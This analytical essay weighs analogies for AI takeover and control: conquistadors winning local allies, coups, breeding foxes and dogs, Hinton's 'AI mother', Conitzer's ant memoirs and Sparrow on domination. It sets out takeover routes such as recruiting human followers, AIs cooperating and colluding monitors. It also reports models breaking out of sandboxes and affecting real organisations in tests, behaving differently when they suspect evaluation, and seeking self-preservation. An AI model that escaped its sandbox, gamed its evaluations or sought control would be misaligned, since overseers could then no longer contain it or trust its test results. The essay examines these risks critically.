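Cortés got into Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain how he got in. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and he took the city only after an epidemic. In Peru, the civil war mattered more than the number of deaths. Some historians doubt that smallpox killed the old emperor, but whatever killed him, his sons' armies had been fighting each other for years by the time Pizarro arrived.

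Kokotajlo's third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no help from plague or civil war. From 1506 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. But he relied on local allies, had better ships, and wanted only ports, which are much easier to hold from the sea than an empire is. His case shows that disease isn't always necessary for conquest, but not that Cortés would have won without it.

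### Whose conquest was it?

Restall and other recent historians dispute the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered Mexico. In their view, much of the war was among local peoples, with the Spaniards taking part. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites Restall's point that these peoples were often enemies looking for allies against each other. The Tlaxcalans later painted themselves as fellow conquerors, and Spain gave them privileges that other towns didn't get.

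The story that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Aztecs comes largely from the Spaniards themselves, who wrote to the king to ask for titles and pensions and had little reason to credit their Tlaxcalan allies. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, adds that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike and exotic to excuse their own brutality.

Kokotajlo's numbers fit this view better than his phrase "small force" does. He says 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, and his figures for the final siege put the share even higher. By then the two sides were roughly equal in size. Townsend still thinks the Spaniards were important. She puts more weight on technology, including the ships that could keep bringing men, horses and steel, and thinks many local rulers joined Cortés because they could see that more Spaniards would come.

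Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because in his talk he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. People join partly because they expect others to join. If new allies double the army after each victory, 500 men become 128,000 after eight victories. If they add only a tenth each time, 500 men become about 1,070. The army's final size depends far more on how many people it can win over than on its strength when it landed.

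The Tlaxcalans helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs, whom they hated, but then couldn't get rid of the Spaniards. The population of central Mexico fell by roughly 80 or 90 per cent in the century after the conquest, mostly because of disease, and Tlaxcala suffered with the rest. Its leaders' decision to ally with the Spaniards was reasonable given what they knew in 1519. This alliance seems to me a more useful warning about AI than the Spaniards' guns, because people could end up in a similar position without being stupid or losing a battle.

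### Expeditions that failed

Three famous conquests don't show how often such attempts succeed. To the objection that he picked convenient cases, Kokotajlo answers that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe in one generation can't be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so there was no third one for the Spaniards to fail against. He also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This was a fair test of whether there were other successes, but a search for successes can't show how many attempts failed.

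When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. There were also some clear defeats:

- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four people from the expedition eventually reached Mexico.
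- Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, took more than 600 men to Florida in 1539. He died by the Mississippi three years later without having conquered anything.
- Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, invaded Chile. The Mapuche killed him in 1553, and most of their land stayed independent until the nineteenth century.
- Afonso himself failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals. In the early 1520s a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast of Guangdong.

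De Soto and Valdivia had the same weapons as Pizarro and much of the same experience, so those can't have been enough to explain his success. The Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to occupy. The Spaniards did best against empires whose people were used to paying tribute to a distant ruler, because they could take that ruler's place. If the same is true of AI, a country where a few offices or computer systems control nearly everything would be easier to seize than one where many institutions can act on their own.

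A low success rate is less reassuring when there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But attempts by AI systems probably wouldn't be independent. One failed attempt by an AI could put people all over the world on their guard, whereas de Soto's failure in Florida did nothing to prepare the Mapuche for Valdivia.

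### The followers of a would-be conqueror

Turner (2022) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that humans "have come close to taking over the world", and that in 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win. Turner is answering people who think no AI could take over because some problems are too hard mathematically. Someone could have argued in 1940 that Hitler would never manage to supply an army in North America, because finding the best supply routes can take impossibly long. That argument would have been silly, since an army needs only routes that are good enough.

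The example answers that argument, but it is weaker as evidence about takeover. At the end of 1940 Hitler controlled much of Europe, but he had not managed to invade Britain, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had yet entered the war against him. Winning the war in Europe would still have left him far from ruling the world.

Hitler also needed millions of people to vote for him, fight for him and run his railways, and followers can refuse. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin, but civil servants wouldn't carry out the new government's orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after soldiers failed to storm the Russian parliament. Cortés's campaign could have ended in Tlaxcala in 1520 if the leaders there had accepted the Aztec offer.

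Would-be rulers need followers, so they try to make refusal difficult. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't go home. A soldier who would rather refuse may still obey if he expects everyone else to, even if most of the others would also rather refuse. Some takeovers have failed for lack of followers, but many dictators have found enough.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a day, and the paper suggests that an AI could one day organise something similar remotely. The coup shows how fast an established government can fall, but the plotters already commanded the soldiers, and Allende had put General Augusto Pinochet in charge of the army less than three weeks earlier. An AI would first have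 to gain such a position or win over the people who held it. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, so this loss of control wasn't permanent.

### Who would follow an AI?

The Argument notes that some AI agents have already persuaded people to give them a lot of money, although the agents are not yet good at this. Another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Book Review*, describes Truth Terminal, an AI with 250,000 Twitter followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. But following an account on Twitter carries no risk, and Truth Terminal had a human creator who supervised it. In both examples, people committed far less to the AI than Tlaxcala did to Cortés.

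Kokotajlo's own suggestion, closer to the Mexican case, is a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge and have obedient humans to put down the rest. For this to happen, people only have to want help against other people, as the Tlaxcalans did, and don't have to side with AI against humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how it might start. Governments bring AI into decisions about war because the other side may be doing so, and risk "handing over the keys to the city". The paper adds that the companies selling these tools may have exaggerated the threat. Unlike Tlaxcala, a government can test an adviser and replace it, at least until its army no longer works without one.

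An AI's allies might also be other AIs. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* concludes that people would be in trouble if systems with roughly human abilities at research and planning worked together to overthrow humanity. This scenario assumes that the AIs already cooperate. *Book Review* discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's story about an AI called Sable, and considers cooperation among Sable's many instances the most important of the difficult steps. Developers could make that step harder by having some systems watch others, provided that the watchers don't join in.

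Kokotajlo doubts that disunity among AIs would save anyone, because the conquistadors won while fighting each other. He asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another. Manco Inca tried something like it when he sheltered some members of the Spanish faction that had murdered Pizarro in 1541, but they murdered him a few years later. However, he was one unlucky ruler, and he had already lost most of his empire. People who controlled the electricity and the computers could bargain with rival AIs from a much better position.

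Machines could also replace followers. Kokotajlo mentions software that pilots drones, aims missile defences and breaks into computer networks, none of which requires new weapons. Unlike the soldiers in Moscow, who could decide not to attack, a drone flies wherever its software sends it. The more of an army's work such machines do, the fewer people an AI or a general must persuade in order to take over.

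## Dogs, owls and mothers: when the weaker party shapes the stronger

People build AI systems, decide what to train them on and discard the versions they dislike. This is the largest difference between AI and the cases so far, since gorillas did not shape humans and the Aztecs had no say in what Cortés wanted. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom writes that our one advantage is that "we get to make the first move". A few analogies include such a first move, but they differ greatly in how much it seems to help.

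### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom's book opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after their young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. They decide to find an owlet or an egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they shouldn't first learn how to tame an owl. An older bird answers that they should start by finding an egg, which will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look. The few who stay behind soon find it very hard to study owl-taming without an owl to practise on. Bostrom doesn't reveal the ending, and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

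The fable makes the danger look more certain than it is. Owls eat small birds, and this one will hatch with that appetite whatever the sparrows do, because they choose only which egg to steal. A new AI system has no ancestors that hunted people, and its developers have far more choice over what it is like. The fable is mainly about the sparrows looking for an egg before they learn to tame an owl, and this part fits AI better. A company that builds a powerful system before learning to control it makes money, while one that stops to study control may lose its customers to a rival.

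Scronkfinkle's followers are also better off than they were in 2014, because developers now have plenty of owlets. Researchers can study how today's AI systems misbehave and test remedies on them. This will help with a superintelligence only if methods that work on an owlet also work on a grown owl. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, worries about this and has called AI a "cute tiger cub". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that people should worry unless they can be very sure that the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up.

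Raising real tigers has had mixed results. In 2003 a seven-year-old tiger mauled the entertainer Roy Horn in front of a Las Vegas audience, after years of performing with him. Horn always maintained that the tiger had been trying to help him, so its motive remained unclear even after the attack. But Horn had only tamed his tigers, which changes how individual animals behave. Domestication changes what a whole line of animals is like from birth, and is closer to what AI developers are trying to do.

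### Breeding for friendliness

Dogs descend from wolves, and people have had well over ten thousand years to make them friendlier. Selection can work much faster. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, letting only about a tenth of each generation breed. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent did. The experiment had a head start, because the foxes came from fur farms, where their ancestors had lived in cages for decades. Still, it is good evidence that someone who controls which animals breed can change their temperament, and not just their outward behaviour, within a human lifetime.

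Developers have much finer tools than Belyaev had. They can train a system on examples of good conduct, reward it for behaving well, test thousands of copies and sometimes examine what it represents internally. They can produce a new generation in months. If selection can produce a friendly temperament at all, developers should be able to produce one sooner than a fox breeder could.

Breeders get the traits they select for, but these aren't always what they would have wanted. People bred bulldogs for big heads and flat faces, and most bulldogs now need a Caesarean to give birth. Similarly, a company that selects for AI answers that customers like may get a system that flatters them.

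Another problem is that foxes and dogs are less intelligent than the people who bred them. A fox can't work out that the person testing it is deciding whether it will have cubs, so a fox that acts tame during the test almost certainly is tame. An AI system might know about the test and what happens to systems that fail it. Its good behaviour could then come from a good temperament or from a good guess about what the testers wanted.

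### How well developers shape conduct now

Anthropic's recent Claude models provide some evidence of both the power of selection and this difficulty. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

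Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other such cases, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the set-up. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, nevertheless raised the company's estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

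Anthropic tested how often its models used passwords or files from outside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Gorillas have never been able to change human behaviour in this way. A dog that bit people on 3 per cent of its walks would be a bad family pet, but Anthropic designed the sandbox to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

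Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. An early version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's investigators found similar signs when they examined the model's internal activity during the company's own audits. In 43 per cent of those transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

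A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily pretending. A person who knows a shop has a camera may still be honest when it is off, and Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. But cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent shows that developers can change how a model acts in the sandbox, but not how much of the change would remain if the model were sure that no one was watching.

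Developers use safeguards as well as shaping a model's temperament. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Fable, the one available to everybody. This is like muzzling a dog as well as training it. The safeguards exist mainly to stop people from misusing the model. Such safeguards can also limit the damage if the model's training has failed, but they work best when the model can't remove them.

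### Ants that get what they ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, Conitzer argues that even if developers solved all of this and a superintelligence sincerely did whatever people asked, people might still be unable to ask for the right thing. A superintelligence would have options no human has thought of, so no human can give examples of them. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans. In each, the humans do what the ants' arrangement requires.

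| Memoir | What the humans do for the ants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and spear anteaters | They never study disease, so they are helpless when colonies start dying |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | The old jobs, with free time for science | They identify the deadly fungus and carry on building bridges |
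| 4 | Only pass on information | They can point out food and predators, but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Act on their science, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead sick ants away, but may not make a fungicide |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
| 7 | What the ants would want if they understood everything | A council has to guess, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

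The second memoir is the familiar story of a system that finds an unwelcome way to earn its reward. Conitzer's version is worse than most because nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant, whereas people can at least see afterwards what they did wrong when an AI turns everything into paperclips. The next three memoirs describe limits on what the humans may do, meant to prevent such surprises. Each limit that would rule out the farms also rules out the cure for the fungus. The last two memoirs describe looser limits, under which the ants lose their influence over what happens, either because they can't know about it or because the council's own theories mostly determine it.

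Conitzer calls the analogy "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved and AI is our own creation, but thinks this doesn't matter when asking what success would look like. A more important difference is that ants can't deliberately use things they don't understand, while people do it all the time. Most people who take antibiotics couldn't explain how they work. They rely on trials, on doctors who can lose their licences, and on having seen other patients recover. People could judge some of a superintelligence's proposals in the same way, by asking for small trials first or having a second system look for flaws.

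Conitzer thinks AI will probably become that far beyond us eventually, partly because quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what humans can grasp. After a century, physicists still have little intuition for it. Yet engineers have used the theory to build lasers and computer chips, and governments have made reasonable decisions about both. People who understand a theory poorly are still in a much stronger position than an ant. The memoirs give more reason to worry about decisions that can't start with a small trial, such as what to do with the rest of the galaxy.

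Conitzer suggests that, for decisions like that, aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. One such problem is whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them without our help, although Conitzer warns that we might not like the result, for instance if it were right to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards. If there are none, the ants' council can only choose its answer, because there is nothing to discover. Conitzer doesn't conclude that the work is hopeless. He thinks many researchers really have more modest systems in mind, which could still be dangerous and which their methods may suit.

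### The mother and the baby

Hinton thinks there is one real case in which a less intelligent party steers a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. Dogs and foxes are less intelligent than their breeders, and Conitzer's ants are imaginary. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the right model for AI was "a mother being controlled by her baby". The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* reports his view that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", and Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes him as saying, "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me." He expects any intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He rejects the idea of keeping such systems submissive because they will find ways round it, and says they could control us as easily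 as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

Hinton explained the idea at more length in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that a great deal of evolution went into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton argued that an AI with similar feelings could rewrite its own code to remove them but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because doing so would be bad for the baby. If one AI mother turned against us, he said, the others would restrain it.

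The argument is strongest on whether an AI would rewrite its own values. An agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it, so if an AI really cared about people, no one would need to stop it from changing its values. The same reasoning applies to an AI that cares about the wrong thing, so it is very important to get the caring right at the start. Hinton admitted at the conference that he wasn't sure how to do this technically, and he told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months.

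The evolution of maternal care suggests how hard it might be to build an AI that cares for people. Mammals have been raising young for around 200 million years, and in every generation the mothers who cared too little left fewer descendants. Developers can't risk anywhere near that many failures with a superintelligence. Even after all that selection, maternal care isn't perfectly reliable, and a frightened hamster may eat her litter. Instincts also respond to signals that something else can imitate. A reed warbler will wear itself out feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick begs in the right way. An AI built to look after whatever seems human might similarly devote itself to something that isn't human.

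In Hinton's example of a mother and baby, evolution shaped the mother and the baby just benefits, so it isn't quite a case of the weaker party shaping the stronger. With AI, people would first have to do the shaping themselves, and then depend on the AI as a baby depends on its mother.

Other critics object to Hinton's picture of motherhood. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay by a mother of two, says that the instinct is powerful but comes and goes, that on some nights exhaustion replaces it altogether, and that it can turn into domination presented as care. She also thinks Hinton has the roles reversed, because we made AI and are therefore its parents. One reader answers that an AI needn't get tired or have anything else to do, so the weaknesses of human maternal instinct may not carry over. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*,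 calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine and self-sacrificing, and would rather have governance and accountability. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but Hinton could meet it by talking about fathers or nurses without changing his argument.

The word "controlled" is a bigger problem. A baby can get its mother to feed it at three in the morning, but it can't decide where the family lives, dismiss its mother or overrule her about a vaccination. By the definition of loss of control used for the other cases, a baby has no control at all. According to Boran, Hinton has said that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", and he means this as an advantage. His proposal is therefore a way to make loss of control turn out well rather than to prevent it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the proposal for roughly this reason. She told Egan that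 AI should preserve human dignity and agency, and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity.

Another reader of the essay on maternal instinct suggests house cats as a better example, because they get humans to feed and house them largely by triggering our instinct to look after babies. Some cats even add a high note like a baby's cry to their purr when they want food. Cats are a good example of a weaker party getting what it wants from a stronger one, but owners have most of them neutered and decide whether they ever go outside.

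### When the stronger party stops needing the weaker

Cats and their owners both gain from living together. An optimistic argument from biology, mentioned earlier in the discussion of trading with ants, holds that such arrangements are normal and that powerful parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Humans have a mutualistic relationship with their gut bacteria, which help digest food and get a home in return. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer who sees a jellyfish avoids conflict by swimming somewhere else. Most people are indifferent to plankton.

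In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander peacefully through herds of gelada monkeys, although they could easily eat the young. The wolves catch far more rodents among the monkeys than they do alone, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators, so the relationship looks like mutualism between a predator and its natural prey. When researchers once saw a wolf seize an infant, the other monkeys attacked the wolf, made it drop the infant and drove it away for good. The wolves benefit from the peace, and the monkeys can also punish them for breaking it.

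Counting examples doesn't establish how likely such outcomes are for us. Most pairs of species hardly ever meet, so the list will always include more species like plankton, which people rarely encounter, than species like gorillas. The relevant species are those that live where people want to farm or build, and even on this argument, indifference has been very destructive for those in the rainforest.

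Its defenders argue that a superintelligence would not be a special case. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so they see no reason to expect how often each happens to change. An AI that wanted rare orchids, for example, might find it easier to pay people to look for them than to build many robots to do it.

This overlooks that greater ability also makes the partner easier to replace. The stronger party has a selfish reason to keep up the relation only while the weaker one takes fewer resources than the best substitute. That reason weakens as the stronger party gets better at making substitutes, with no similar change for the weaker party.

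Horses fared badly once people stopped needing them. Butler thought in 1863 that people would be comfortable as the machines' horses and dogs, because the machines would need them. At the time people needed horses too, and around 1915 Americans owned roughly 26 million horses and mules. Then they bought tractors, lorries and cars, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners had nothing against horses, but they stopped breeding them and sent many of the old ones to slaughter because a horse, unlike a tractor, has to be fed even when it isn't working.

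Dogs did much better than horses, though many of them also lost their jobs. Small dogs called turnspits used to run inside a wheel that turned roasting meat in British kitchens, and the breed died out when clockwork replaced them. Dogs in general flourished because people enjoyed their company, which no machine of the time could supply. People also keep most of the remaining horses because they are fond of them, and many of these horses have easier lives than cart horses did. When the stronger party no longer needs the weaker one, the weaker one's fate depends on whether the stronger party likes it.

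Richards and colleagues expect mutualism between humans and AI, but they accept that once machines ran the whole economy, a superintelligence might kill people because it considered them superfluous or a drain on resources. Mutualism is therefore a reasonable forecast only for the years when AI needs people, unless developers use those years to make systems that care about people for some other reason.

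### Pets and livestock

Domestication by AI would not have to be a catastrophe, according to the argument for mutualism, even if the AI in a sense farmed us for whatever we could offer it. Its example is Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy finding food. They may be bored, but few people would say domestication has been a disaster for them.

Bengal cats are a favorable example of domestication, because people breed them as expensive pets. Chickens are also domesticated, and by numbers they are among the most successful birds that have ever lived, with more than twenty billion alive at any time. People slaughter more than 70 billion a year, most at about six weeks old. Breeders have changed them so much that a meat chicken of 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed raised on the same food. Many modern birds have trouble walking. Yet farmers make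 sure that chickens eat, and they don't hate them, avoid them or treat them with indifference.

Chickens and Bengal cats differ mainly in what people want from them. We want cats to be charming, so they have to be alive and reasonably content, whereas chickens are most useful to us dead. It is hard to think of anything a superintelligence would want from human bodies, so it seems unlikely to farm us as we farm chickens. But it would also decide how many people there were and what they were like, much as a breeder chooses a friendly dog's parents and usually sells its puppies.

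Pets also depend on continued affection. American animal shelters still put down hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs a year. Most are healthy enough to be adopted, but there aren't enough homes.

### Living by permission

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Most people who worry about this remark try to work out how to make AI friendly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they have missed what is wrong with being a pet. A pet with a kind owner may run all over the house, but only because the owner allows it.

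Sparrow takes this idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests. A kind dictator therefore dominates people even if he never interferes with them. A democratic government does interfere, but not arbitrarily, because people can challenge its decisions in public and vote it out. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence, and would work to please it as dogs and cats work to please us.

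Sparrow argues that we would be unfree even under a friendly AI that consulted us and carried out only what we decided, because it could stop consulting us whenever it liked. He holds that this would be true even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to stop, because if it *did* want to harm us, it could. He admits that this stretches our ideas about freedom to their limits. In his view, we would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence that way, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. He concludes that research on friendly AI is a distraction, and that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider building it.

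This argument goes too far if domination is all or nothing. Any large enough group of neighbours could already overpower a single person, and the police and judges who would stop them are people who could join in. We don't usually call ourselves slaves because of this, since it is very unlikely to happen and we have some ways to prevent it. If domination comes in degrees, how free we are depends partly on how likely an AI is to turn against us, and people working on friendly AI are trying to make that less likely. Some people would also put other things before freedom. Somebody whose child is dying might accept a kind master who could cure the child, and Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which we should agree to be pets.

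But he is right that kindness doesn't replace the ability to object. Conitzer's council means well, but the ants it sends off at nearly the speed of light can't tell it that they would rather have stayed at home. A baby is just as dependent on its mother, and we don't think of this as slavery, largely because the baby will grow up and be able to argue with her. Under Hinton's AI mothers, people would stay dependent permanently.
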